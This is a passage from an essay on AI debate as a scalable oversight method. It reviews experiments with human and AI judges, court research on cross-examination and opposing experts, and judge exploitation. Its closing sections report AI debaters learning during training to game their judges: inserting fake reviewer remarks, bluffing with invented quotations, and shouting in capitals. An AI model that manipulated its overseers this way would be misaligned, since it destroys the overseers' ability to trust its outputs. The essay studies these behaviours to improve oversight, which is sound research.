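These tests compare each group only with itself, so they don't show that the opponent made the difference. One group can improve significantly and the other not, even when the difference between them isn't significant. At the end, 53 of 92 debate judges and 39 of 80 consultancy judges were right, and a simple test of that difference gives p of about 0.25. Comparing how much each group changed gives p of about 0.035, before any correction for the study's many comparisons. But the debate group started ten points lower, well below chance, and would have been expected to gain almost nine points if its members had tossed a coin for their second answer.

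The 57.6 per cent figure is also not far from chance, since someone who tosses a coin 92 times will get 53 or more heads about 9 per cent of the time.

Two further groups in the study, of 127 and 105 people, also read a debate and gave a verdict before a group discussion. Accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent in the larger group and from 50.5 to 54.3 per cent in the smaller one. Across all 324 people who gave verdicts before and after a debate on the same claim, it rose from 48.5 to 58.6 per cent. This ten-point gain is smaller than the headline figure of sixteen, but the larger sample makes it very unlikely to be due to chance.

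The difference between debate and consultancy has a p-value of about 0.1 with all 324 people included, whether one compares final accuracy or the change in accuracy. So there is good evidence that people judged these claims better after reading a debate than before it, but weaker evidence that they judged them better than they would have with a single advocate.

### Whose minds changed?

A change in accuracy is the net effect of some people correcting a wrong answer and others abandoning a right one. The published percentages are enough to separate the two. For debate, the last row again uses all 324 people.

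| Exchange | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 31% | 46% |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 15% | 45% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 44% | 41% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 16% | 35% |

In both studies, an opponent helped people keep the right answers they already had, but did not help them correct more of their mistakes. In the study by Carro and colleagues, a single consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, and was as likely to talk people out of the right answer as into it. In the COVID-19 study, when a judge had the right answer and a single consultant argued for the wrong one, the consultant changed the judge's mind about half the time.

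The pattern was clearest among judges with mainstream views. Rahman and colleagues found no significant difference between debate and consultancy in how sceptics changed their answers.

This suggests that an opposing AI helps the engineer most where she already has sound judgement that a fluent AI might talk her out of, such as how her own plant behaves in winter. There is less reason to expect it to help with chemistry she never studied.

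The table also suggests that debate does more than persuade. After a debate, people changed their minds two to three times as often when they had been wrong as when they had been right, so something connected with the truth was influencing them. The pattern held when Rahman and colleagues separated judges by their initial confidence, which suggests that it did not arise only because people with wrong answers were less sure of them and easier to sway. Among the least confident, debate led people to correct 61.5 per cent of their wrong answers and abandon 11.8 per cent of their right ones. Among the most confident, the figures were 33.3 and 13.1 per cent.

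In the main debate condition of the study by Carro and colleagues, however, people who began with a false belief about the general topic (for example, that supersonic aircraft had never worked reliably) improved from 20.0 to 44.4 per cent accuracy on the specific claim. That is a large improvement, but it is still below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

### More judges, or only the confident ones

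If one judge is right only slightly more often than chance, a utility might ask several. After 216 people had each read a debate, Carro and colleagues sorted them into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate and took each group's majority verdict. The majority was right 43.1 per cent of the time before reading the debate and 62.5 per cent afterwards. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the post-debate figure to 65.3 per cent.

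This is about what arithmetic predicts. If three independent judges are each right with probability q, the majority is right with probability

3q² − 2q³,

which is 0.63 for q = 0.586, the average accuracy after a debate. By the same reasoning, about 90 judges would be enough for a majority that is right 95 per cent of the time. But that assumes that the judges make their mistakes independently. People who read the same misleading argument will tend to make the same mistake, so the real figure could be much higher, or no number of judges might be enough.

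Letting judges talk to each other didn't make them more accurate. Groups of two to four people discussed the debate for three to ten minutes, and their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent. Their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1 on a scale of 0 to 100. In another condition, each person discussed the debate with two AI models. Confidence rose there too, and accuracy went from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance.

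A different approach is to act only when the judge is sure. Carro and colleagues pooled the verdicts from their debate and deliberation conditions and found that 61.3 per cent were right. This rose to 74.0 per cent among verdicts with a confidence of at least 75. Raising the threshold to 85 improved accuracy only to 75.0 per cent, and only 27.6 per cent of the verdicts met it. A utility that used the higher threshold would still get one approval in four wrong, and would have no decision on most of its questions.

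Judges' confidence is also a less reliable sign of accuracy when the AI has no opponent. In the consultancy condition, where judges talked to only one AI, average confidence rose from 57.4 to 73.4 while accuracy fell slightly. An engineer who feels much surer after talking to one AI may be responding only to how well it argues.

Even after a debate, people tend to be too sure of themselves. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 if the verdict was right, 0 if not). Lower is better, and saying "50 per cent" every time scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.335 after consultancies and 0.231 after debates. Since 70.1 per cent of the verdicts after debates were right, saying "70 per cent" every time would have scored about 0.21. The judges' overconfidence therefore worsened their score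 by more than their ability to tell which verdicts were most likely to be right improved it.

Michael and colleagues scored their judges more harshly:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds).

A judge who says 50–50 at the start and stops scores −1, while one who gives the right answer a probability of 1 per cent loses more than six points. The average score was −0.89 in debates between people, but between −1.16 and −1.24 in human consultancy and in both GPT-4 conditions. In those three conditions, judges would have scored better on average by stopping at 50–50 at the start, even though they picked the right answer at least 74 per cent of the time. The penalty for extra rounds explains some of this, but most of it comes from the probabilities the judges gave. Bowman's advice to stay at 50–50 until the reasons are fully satisfactory therefore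 looks sensible.

### When the judge is a weaker AI

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers who train models by debate mostly use a weaker AI model instead. Results with human judges may not carry over to AI judges. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight models. After hearing both sides, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, a drop that could be chance, and three other commercial models showed no significant change. All three small open models became less accurate, but only Gemma-3-4B fell significantly, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

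This is partly because small models favour whichever side speaks first. Gemma was right 67.7 per cent of the time when the argument for the true statement came first, and 27.3 per cent when it came second. Presenting every debate in both orders exposes this bias but doesn't remove it. Claude Sonnet 4 didn't show this bias when the researchers tested it with assigned beliefs.

To imitate people with prior opinions, Carro and colleagues instructed some models to hold a true or a false belief about the general topic. Claude Sonnet 4 then tended to move further towards the belief it was given, from 91.4 to 93.4 per cent with a true belief and from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent with a false one. Neither change is significant, and the model may only have been following its instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro moved the other way with a false belief, from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent.

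Panels of AI judges were not much better. Panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that decided by majority vote did not gain significantly from the debate. When three copies had to discuss the case and agree, accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. Copies in the minority gave up their answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent in more varied panels, for which the researchers drew seven judges at random from five models and gave them different backgrounds.

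Other studies are more favourable to AI judges. In Khan and colleagues' experiments with hidden stories, GPT-4 Turbo judged correctly 76 per cent of the time after debates and 54 per cent after consultancies. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants, and it judged correctly 78.5 per cent of the time after debates, more often than the participants themselves.

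Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. A model without access to a story starts near 50 per cent accuracy, so quotations from the story can help it a lot. Debate adds little when the model already has information about the subject, such as Concorde, and can still mislead it.

### A harder comparison than consultancy

Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat. Whether the engineer should rely on a debate depends on her alternatives, such as checking the claim herself or believing the first AI without checking.

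Some of the studies allow a comparison with direct verification. All figures are percentages of right answers.

| Study | Before or without help | Consultancy | Debate | Reading the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | about 50 | 74 | 84 | about 92.5 |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | 60 | 78 | 88 | 89 or more |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2 | 60.0 | 70.1 | not measured |
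| Carro and colleagues, all 324 people | 48.5 | 48.8 | 58.6 | not measured |

In the last column, Michael and colleagues estimated the 92.5 per cent from the debaters' own opinions of whether the official answers were correct. The 89 per cent comes from people who read the stories for an earlier study. Khan and colleagues treat it as a minimum for their own questions, because they kept only those that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly. With those reservations, a debate about a hidden text got judges most of the way to the accuracy of someone who had read it. The judges also had little to read, since Khan and colleagues limited each transcript to 900 words and Michael and colleagues' sessions averaged about 1,000.

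For the claims about science and technology, debate seems to fall far short of a human's own check. Judges who had only the debate were right less than 60% of the time. Anyone with a search engine could have found out within a minute or two that, for example, Concorde carried passengers.

Simply believing the AI is a harder baseline to beat than consultancy. In ordinary use, an AI argues for the answer it thinks best, which researchers call open consultancy. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could improve on such an AI. Each of 106 freelancers got 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first stated how likely each of two answers was. They then saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching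 the question online. Half also got suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up.

After their research, participants with suggestions were right on 73 per cent of the questions and those without on 74 per cent. GPT-4 was right on 75 per cent, so both groups would have done at least as well by accepting all its answers without checking them.

Their research even made them more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, although less so than in its right ones. One participant, whose trust in a wrong answer had grown, explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI." The participant trusted the answer more because it had survived their own search, but they were a weak opponent, since someone who doesn't know surgery is unlikely to find the flaw in an answer about surgery. GPT-4's suggestions did little to help. Experts thought that only 39 per cent of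 its suggestions for the questions it had got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

An opponent that knows surgery might have found the disputing information. Recchia and colleagues tried this only in a small preliminary experiment, with 192 people and the older GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time. People who talked with it were right 69 per cent of the time, and those who also read one argument for each answer were right 73 per cent of the time, which is not significantly different from the model alone. The short debate may have undone some of the harm people did by second-guessing the model, but it didn't help them catch its errors.

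They also looked again at an influential experiment from 2022 in which people working with a language model did better than either people or the model alone. On questions of factual knowledge, those who reached the right answer had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who got it wrong, 4.5 against 5.6 on average. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. That would produce better scores without anyone detecting an error. (Harder questions probably also led to longer conversations, so the message counts alone don't prove it.)

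Deferring to an AI can make a large difference to accuracy, as the results for the AI judges in the study by Carro and colleagues show. Before reading any debate, and with no assigned belief, the commercial models judged 84 to 93 per cent of the claims correctly. A participant who had asked Gemini 3 Flash and believed its answers would have been right about 93 per cent of the time, while the people who read a debate between two copies of a stronger model were right 58.6 per cent of the time.

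A person who defers to an AI never catches its errors. If the AI is wrong about 7 per cent of such questions, she is wrong about the same 7 per cent, and if it has some reason to mislead her, she has no protection. Debate is meant for those cases, but a judge who is right 58.6 per cent of the time will wrongly overrule a good AI far more often than she corrects it.

Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges using a method like debate had done better than they would with open consultancy from a leading model. The studies by Rahman, Carro and their colleagues didn't test open consultancy, because the researchers assigned the consultants their answers. A suitable experiment would let one AI choose its own answer, have a second AI attack that answer, and count separately how many wrong and how many right answers people reject.

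## What do courts show about lay judges and opposing experts?

Courts asked lay people to choose between experts long before AI debaters existed. John Henry Wigmore, an American authority on the law of evidence, called cross-examination the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth." Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, quote this along with his warning that a lawyer can also "make the truth appear like falsehood." They also cite the legal historian John Langbein, who called Wigmore's praise "nothing more than an article of faith."

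Learned Hand, later a well-known federal judge, raised a more basic objection in 1901. Courts call experts because jurors don't understand the subject, so Hand asked how jurors could choose between two statements "each founded upon an experience confessedly foreign in kind to their own" (quoted in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*). Goldman raised the same problem of two experts a century later. Hand noted that courts had once picked jurors who knew the subject or asked skilled people to advise the court, and he considered the newer practice of calling them as witnesses an anomaly. Saks (2023) calls judging the experts' credibility instead of their statements "more of an illusion than a solution."

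American law still relies largely on Wigmore's answer. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told trial judges to keep unreliable science out of court. It expected cross-examination, opposing evidence and instructions on the burden of proof to protect the jury from any that got in.

### What mock jurors notice

Psychologists have tested this expectation by writing several versions of a trial, some in which the expert's research is sound and others in which it has a planted flaw. If a safeguard works, jurors trust the flawed research less but still trust the sound research. If they trust both less, they have become more sceptical but no better at telling the two apart.

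In 2008, Lora Levett and Margaret Kovera tested how opposing experts affect mock jurors. The jurors read trial transcripts in which a defence expert presented research of varying quality. Some transcripts had no opposing expert. In others, a prosecution expert testified and either criticised the defence expert's methods or did not. Both kinds of prosecution testimony led to more guilty verdicts, whether the defence expert's research was sound or flawed.

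According to Kovera in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, the disagreement made jurors question whether other scientists accepted the research, and they came to doubt both experts. An engineer who reacted this way to an AI's objections would reject both sound and unsound calculations, so d and f would rise together.

Kovera reports one exception, from an experiment she published with Jones in 2015. The opposing expert used a visual demonstration to show jurors the study's flaws and explain why they invalidated its conclusions, and this helped jurors tell good research from bad. This resembles step 23, where the engineer can see the mistake for herself.

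An opposing expert also seemed to help in a later mock trial for sexual assault, in which 155 participants heard invalid testimony about a hair comparison. A defence expert who explained the testimony's limits led to more not-guilty verdicts, while instructions from the judge had no effect. But the forensic testimony was always invalid, so jurors who had simply stopped trusting experts would have voted the same way.

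The results for cross-examination are mixed too. According to Kovera, an experiment by Austin and Kovera (2015) found that scientifically informed questions helped jurors recognise that a study had no control group. This flaw is fairly easy to explain. For example, other experiments by Kovera and her colleagues used a study of how sexually suggestive material affects men's behaviour towards women at work. If the researcher didn't also observe men who hadn't seen the material, nobody can tell whether it made a difference.

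Informed questions did not help jurors with two harder flaws: a measure that doesn't measure what it should and a psychological test that gives inconsistent results. Jurors may also need less help spotting a missing control group. McAuliff and Duckworth (2010), in *I Spy with My Little Eye*, gave mock jurors a sound study or one with a missing control group, a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result) or a risk of experimenter bias. Without help, jurors rated only the study with the missing control group lower than the sound one. Although Kovera cites other experiments in which jurors overlooked a missing control group too, cross-examination may work mainly for errors that lay people can almost see for themselves.

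Cross-examination can also fail because attorneys don't ask the right questions. *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert's Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys' and Jurors' Judgments* (Austin, 2013) describes two experiments. In the first, 95 attorneys read about an expert who relied on an intelligence test. They rated the science lower when the test was unreliable, but did not write questions that would have exposed the problem. In the second, mock jurors watched a videotaped trial in which a judge or an attorney did ask informed questions, but the questions didn't help the jurors evaluate the test.

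Attorneys may also object to nearly all expert testimony. In a 2002 study that Kovera summarises, 95 per cent of attorneys said they would try to have an expert's testimony excluded, and the quality of the research made no difference. They also challenged the design of the good study as often as that of the flawed ones, so a judge could not use their objections to distinguish good research from bad.

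An AI opponent as capable as the first AI should be better than a lawyer at finding scientific flaws, so it may not repeat lawyers' failures. Jurors' failures are more worrying because they occurred even when someone had asked the right questions. But the engineer has more technical training than most jurors and can look things up.

Thompson and Scurich (2019) ran a more recent simulated trial with jurors at a county courthouse, reported in *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors’ Evaluations of Forensic Science*. Here too, cross-examination damaged the witness: jurors found a forensic dentist less credible after questions about his subjective methods and his exposure to information that could have biased him. But lowering trust in an expert is useful only if it happens mostly when the expert is wrong.

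### When competition between interested parties is enough

Economists have asked what a decision-maker can learn from people who want to influence her. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) assumes that the information is verifiable, so a party can hide a document but can't forge one.

Under this assumption, a sophisticated decision-maker may not need competition. If she knows what information a party could have and what that party wants, she can treat silence as bad news. For example, she can assume that a house seller who won't show the inspection report has a bad one. Sellers with good reports then have a reason to show them.

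An unsophisticated decision-maker can't reason this way, and competition alone is generally not enough to help her. But Milgrom and Roberts find that it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. When she is about to make the wrong decision, one of the parties would gain from the right one and will show her proof if it has any. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe the condition as some party wanting the truth known, whatever it is.

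AI debate meets part of this condition because its rewards are zero-sum. But if the rules assign the debaters two answers and both are wrong, neither gains by revealing the truth. The engineer avoids this problem because her opponent only has to show that the calculation fails, without defending an alternative. The argument also requires at least one party to have the information, so it doesn't apply if neither AI has noticed the error.

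Verifiability is harder to achieve. The engineer can check the temperature log, just as judges could check the marked quotations in the debates about hidden stories. But she can't verify a true statement about reaction kinetics, even if any chemist could, and the opponent can't show her the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

*Dueling Experts* models a judge who sometimes mistakes good evidence for bad and vice versa. Each expert presents good evidence if it favours his side and fabricates evidence if it doesn't. The experts therefore always contradict each other, and the judge always sees any good evidence that exists. She may not recognise it, which was Hand's objection.

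### An experiment with an answer key

In most trials, nobody knows for certain what the right verdict is. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, avoided this uncertainty by giving 324 students multiple-choice maths problems from the SAT, an American university entrance test. For each problem, two students acted as experts. They were shown the right answer and told the others to pick "a" or "b". The others acted as jurors. They had 60 seconds to answer, and won or lost 50 cents depending on their answer.

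One expert earned 50 cents for every juror who answered correctly, and the other earned 50 cents for every juror who answered wrongly. The jurors knew about these incentives but not which expert had which. Standard theory predicts that jurors will ignore both experts, because an expert could lie freely and an answer of "a" or "b" alone proves nothing.

Boudreau and McCubbins then added other features to this contest. In one version, the experts exchanged reasons over three rounds. In others, they paid a fine for lying, or the experimenters checked their statements and replaced any false ones before the jurors saw them. The table gives estimated changes in percentage points. An asterisk means the 95 per cent confidence interval includes zero.

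| Added to the contest | Jurors' chance of a right answer, compared with having no experts | Experts' chance of telling the truth, compared with the basic contest |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +14* | – |
| Exchange of reasons | +44 | −11* |
| $1 fine for lying | +51 | +41 |
| $15 fine for lying | +56 | +44 |
| Check half the time | +23 | +5* |
| Check half the time, $1 fine if caught | +46 | +41 |

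The version with reasons is the closest to AI debate. The expert who gained from wrong answers lied every time, so the jurors always heard two conflicting answers. They still did much better than students without experts. This result is better evidence for debate than anything from the mock trials.

Exchanging reasons probably worked because a good reason let the jurors check the answer themselves. Boudreau and McCubbins had predicted that it would help only in that case. Many students can also solve an SAT problem in a minute. A second analysis, *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009), found that reasons closed the gap between students with low and high maths scores, but jurors still did worse on hard problems than on easy ones. For the engineer, the reaction kinetics are likely to be a hard problem.

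The evidence that competition between experts helps even when they give no reasons is weaker than the 2008 abstract suggests. The interval around the estimated 14-point gain narrowly includes zero, and the gain came from cases in which both experts told the truth. Jurors seem to have assumed that two experts who agreed were right, which was a good rule here because both experts had seen the right answer and almost never both lied.

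### What else makes a verdict legitimate

A court's verdict binds people who are convinced that it is wrong, so its legitimacy can't depend on accuracy alone. Fairness is part of the reason courts must let the parties know the rules in advance, answer the evidence against them, and challenge the result. Presumably nobody owes the first AI a hearing, so that part of a court's legitimacy doesn't carry over to AI debate. The people with a claim to fair treatment are the engineer the AIs are trying to persuade and the residents who will drink the water.

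There are still good reasons to let the first AI reply. In Fluet and Lanzi's model, cross-examination is an imperfect test of whether a plaintiff has withheld unfavourable evidence, so some honest plaintiffs fail. For a given body of evidence, adding cross-examination moves some of the errors from the plaintiff's favour to the defendant's without reducing the chance of a wrong verdict. Plaintiffs also put less effort into finding evidence when an honest case may fail anyway, so verdicts get worse overall.

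Redirect examination, in which the plaintiff's own lawyer questions the witness again after cross-examination, improves the result. Errors for a given body of evidence then fall below the level without cross-examination. But plaintiffs still have less reason to gather evidence than they would without cross-examination, so the overall effect can be good or bad. Questions from the court can have the same effect as redirect examination. This suggests that in AI debate, the first AI should be able to answer an objection before the engineer decides, unless she can check the disputed step herself.

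Courts also decide in advance which side loses when the evidence is balanced. If the AI that proposes the change bears the burden of proof, an engineer who doubts both AIs will keep the present process, which is a sensible default only if that process is safe.

Witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution for perjury. An AI can't be imprisoned, but its developers could lower its reward in training for every falsehood they detect, including in debates that it wins. The maths experiment offers encouraging evidence that small penalties can work, since a $1 fine made experts more truthful by about as much as a $15 fine, even though a liar who fooled 11 jurors earned $5.50. However, the students may have cared about being caught lying as well as about the dollar, and an AI trained to maximise its reward might still lie if the penalty were smaller than the gain. The experimenters also knew every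 right answer, whereas developers can detect lies only on questions that someone can settle, so they may end up training the AI to tell only lies that nobody can detect. Penalising false statements also wouldn't stop a debater from misleading the engineer by leaving things out.

Disclosure rules deal with some omissions. In American civil cases, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other before trial, and hired experts must explain their opinions in a written report. Prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused. The rules of an AI debate could go further by requiring the first AI to show all forty steps and letting the opponent question copies of it, which no court can do with a witness. The developer could publish both systems' track records and how it trained them. A utility that buys a closed commercial product may get none of this unless it insists.

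Appeal courts mainly check whether the trial followed the law, and seldom reconsider which witness was right. A reviewer could easily do the same for an AI debate, because there is a complete transcript. She could check whether the opponent saw the whole calculation, whether the first AI had a chance to reply, and whether the engineer read the right table. Rerunning the debate with the same two AIs would be a poor appeal, since they may miss the same errors. The utility can also reopen its decision whenever it gets new measurements of the treated water, while courts are reluctant to reopen a final verdict.

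Finally, someone has to answer for the decision. Jurors usually give no reasons and face no consequences for a mistaken verdict, but the trial judge explains her rulings and a higher court can overturn them. The engineer decides on the facts, as a juror does, but she also signs her name, and her employer or a regulator can ask her why, which gives her a reason to be careful. Still, it would be unfair to blame her for chemistry that everyone knew she couldn't check. She can reasonably answer for the steps she read and for following the procedure, while the utility and the developer answer for how often the procedure fails. When a weaker AI model acts as judge, as it often does in debate training, nobody in the debate can be held to account, so the company that runs the debate has to answer for its verdicts.

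## Does cross-examination stop a debater from manipulating the judge?

An opponent can point out a false statement, but a debater can also sway a judge without saying anything false, for example by overwhelming her with detail or using words that sound expert. Researchers call it judge exploitation, or judge hacking, when a debater wins by using a judge's predictable errors instead of by being right. If this is easy, the engineer's calculation may survive cross-examination because the first AI was good at manipulating her, and she would then learn little about the water from the result.

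### Detective stories with a planted tactic

Liu and colleagues tested whether such tactics still work when another debater argues the other side. They had AI debaters argue about four short detective stories with known culprits. One side accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect, chosen because many readers had suspected that person. Each debate had six speeches, in which both sides presented some facts, then made their accusations, then replied. The researchers told the debaters not to invent evidence.

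They then rewrote one side's accusation and reply to include one of four tactics. With anchoring, the debater kept returning to the facts of its opening speech and built its later arguments around them. With verbosity, it added another reason and used many more words. The third tactic was a recurring logical fallacy, such as a false dilemma, and the fourth was legal or forensic jargon. Each story had one plain debate and sixteen manipulated ones (four tactics, on either side, in two versions), for a total of 68 debates. The analysis covered 369 people, who each judged one debate and earned an extra 50 cents for identifying the real culprit.

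On average, the tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). That side won about 59 per cent of the manipulated debates, compared with about half if the tactics had had no effect. The estimates for single tactics ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none of the four was statistically significant alone. Only about 75 people saw each tactic, which is too few to tell which ones work.

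The plain debates make the result harder to interpret. The side that spoke first won 70.8 per cent of them, compared with 66.9 per cent of the debates in which it used a tactic and 49.7 per cent of those in which its opponent used one. So in the raw figures, the tactics helped only the side that spoke second. This may be chance, since only 72 people judged a plain debate.

The judges also did no better than guessing in the manipulated debates, finding the culprit about 51.5 per cent of the time. The tactics can't easily explain this, because they helped the right side as often as the wrong one. People who have no firm view of who is right are probably easier to sway than an engineer who has just read the temperature log.

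Two features of the design limit what we can learn from the study about cross-examination. First, Liu and colleagues showed each manipulated debate to six AI models and kept it only if at least one model's verdict moved in the direction the tactic was meant to push it and none moved the other way. They rewrote the debates that failed. The 8.6 points were therefore measured on tactics that had already worked on at least one AI judge, and ordinary jargon may have a smaller effect. But training a debater to win selects for effective tactics much more heavily than this filtering does.

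The second feature matters more. When the researchers added a tactic to one side, they kept the other side's speeches from the plain debate. The opponent could not object to the jargon or point out the fallacy, because it was answering an earlier version of the argument. The experiment shows that hearing an opposing case does not protect people from rhetoric, but it did not test whether an opponent that responds to the rhetoric would protect them.

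A shift of this size changes how much confidence a surviving claim deserves. In the earlier illustration, the opponent refutes 80 per cent of false claims and wrongly defeats 10 per cent of true ones, so a claim's survival raises the engineer's confidence in it from 0.50 to 0.82. If the first AI's tactics add 8.6 points to its chance of surviving, whether its claim is true or false, her confidence should rise only to 0.78. If the opponent gains the 8.6 points instead, her confidence in a surviving claim should rise to 0.88, but she will reject almost 19 per cent of true claims. She could allow for the tactics if she knew which side was using them, but most of the judges in the experiment did not know.

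### Who speaks first

Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41 per cent when it spoke second. That means they chose the first speaker 63 per cent of the time when it was right and 59 per cent when it was wrong, so speaking order mattered far more than which side was telling the truth.

This looks like a large bias towards the first speaker, but the study can't separate the effect of speaking order from differences between the stories. The truth always came first in two stories and always second in the other two, and the two in which it came first may have been easier.

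The usual remedy is to have each side go first in half of the debates. In training, this stops speaking order from favouring true or false answers over thousands of debates. It doesn't help a person who reads one debate in one order. Two people could read it in opposite orders and reach no verdict if they disagree, but an objection to step 23 makes little sense to someone who hasn't read the calculation it objects to. The engineer could still read the objection and check the table before she reads the first AI's defence of the step, so that she forms her own view of the evidence first.

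Juries help less than expected because a good tactic exploits a weakness that many jurors share. If three independent judges all read the debate in the unfavourable order and each is right 41 per cent of the time, their majority will be right 37 per cent of the time. In the favourable order, where each is right 63 per cent of the time, the majority will be right 69 per cent. The jury therefore increases the effect of order. Showing each order to half the jurors would prevent this, but no similar fix exists for jargon, which every juror has to read.

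### Naming the tactic

If the problem is that the opponent couldn't respond, the obvious remedy is to let it tell the judge what the other side is doing. Liu and colleagues' results give some reason to think this would change verdicts. After giving a verdict, each judge said whether she had noticed biased arguing and which side had done more of it. Of the 297 people who judged a manipulated debate, 88 (30 per cent) identified the manipulative side and 33 (11 per cent) identified the tactic. Those who identified the side voted for it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the other judges.

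However, they were no better at finding the culprit, with 52.3 per cent right compared with 51.2 per cent of the others. This makes sense, because a debater can use jargon to support a true conclusion, and someone who marks it down for the jargon moves away from the truth. It is also uncertain whether seeing bias led people to reject a side or rejecting a side led them to see bias. The researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, and people may be inclined to call the side they have just rejected the biased one.

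False alarms are a worse problem for this remedy. Of the people who judged a plain debate, 48.6 per cent said they had noticed biased arguing, compared with 55.2 per cent of those who judged a manipulated one. Judges will therefore often believe an opponent that falsely accuses the first AI of hiding behind jargon. Since the opponent gains by winning, it has a reason to make the accusation every time.

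So the opponent should have to support each objection with something the judge can check. If it calls a reply about "inactivation credit" empty, it can have a copy of the first AI restate the reply in words the engineer uses at work, and she can see whether the restatement still supports step 23. If it calls an argument padded, it can name the one claim among twenty on which the conclusion depends. If it calls an argument fallacious, it can give another argument of the same form with an absurd conclusion. Each of these would show the judge the flaw, as a demonstration did for the mock jurors who learned to tell good research from bad. Liu and colleagues didn't test this, so it's a guess that it would work.

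Another way to address this problem is to give the judge a checklist. In the detective study, 242 people explained their verdicts, and those who relied on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide, as earlier researchers have proposed for courts.

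The 31-point difference probably overstates how much a checklist could help. Detective stories tend to put the solution in physical clues. In one of the four stories, a mother says her son left his packed lunch on the kitchen counter, but the narrator has seen it in his locker at school. People who mentioned such a clue may also have been given an easier debate. Still, a short checklist would suit the engineer. She could ask which fact the verdict depends on, whether she has seen the document it comes from, whether that document covers her plant, and whether the other side has answered. Jargon and length have much less effect on someone who is looking for a specific fact, such as a temperature in a log.

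A checklist's usefulness depends on the person or model that fills it in. The AI judge wrongly dismissed the objection about n = 0 even though it had written out a table of checks. A checklist also can't prompt the human judge to check a fact that neither side has mentioned.

### What debaters learn when winning is rewarded

Liu and colleagues told their debaters which tactics to use. Debaters can also discover tactics during training, and Kenton and colleagues recorded some of these in their experiments with mathematics problems. The judge, which they did not train further, solved about two thirds of the problems on its own.

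When there was no critic, the AI writing the solutions learned to insert remarks in the voice of the judge or of a critic, as though somebody had already reviewed the work. About 90 per cent of its solutions contained such remarks by 30 per cent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 per cent. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge itself never changed, so what it was reading must have caused this.

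Adding a critic stopped that behaviour from taking over. The judge's verdicts continued to track whether answers were correct, and the author's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic. A model that Kenton and colleagues trained on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate recovered 45 per cent of the gap, though that is only about two percentage points. With a critic, accuracy then held steady, whereas without one it fell as training went on. This is more useful than the higher peak, because on questions with no answer key a developer can't see when accuracy peaks and stop training there.

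Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, even when its instructions were to put the truth first and confirm correct solutions. It found steps that the author had skipped, but it also complained about trivial ambiguities in the wording of a problem. According to Kenton and colleagues, it also used bold type and capital letters to insist that a solution contained a catastrophic flaw.

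The length limit mentioned earlier was essential, because accuracy collapsed when the critic could win by verbosity. The researchers tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, and critics with 150 words were more aggressive and sometimes dominated. But a critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error, so the engineer might learn that step 23 is wrong without learning why.

The most direct evidence on whether a reply protects the judge comes from a further experiment by Kenton and colleagues. They weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. The critic then learned to bluff by inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the author had misread the question, and the judge often believed it. When the author could answer the critic, the judge went back to discussing the mathematics, and solutions became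 almost as accurate as those from training with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, adding a reply had made no difference.

So the right of reply limited manipulation here, though neither side behaved well. The author used its reply to write in capitals and accuse the critic. A simpler remedy for invented quotations is software that marks genuine ones, as in the debates about hidden stories.

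Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding critics for the truth. A critic rewarded for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct classification improved only slowly. A debater can know the truth and still have trouble getting a weaker judge to accept it, so a tactic that works regardless of the truth may be easier to learn. When the researchers cut the training data to a fifth, skill at exploiting the judge still carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, while each problem needs its own mathematics. If so, a trick that an AI learns from a few thousand training questions could work just as well on a question about disinfectant.

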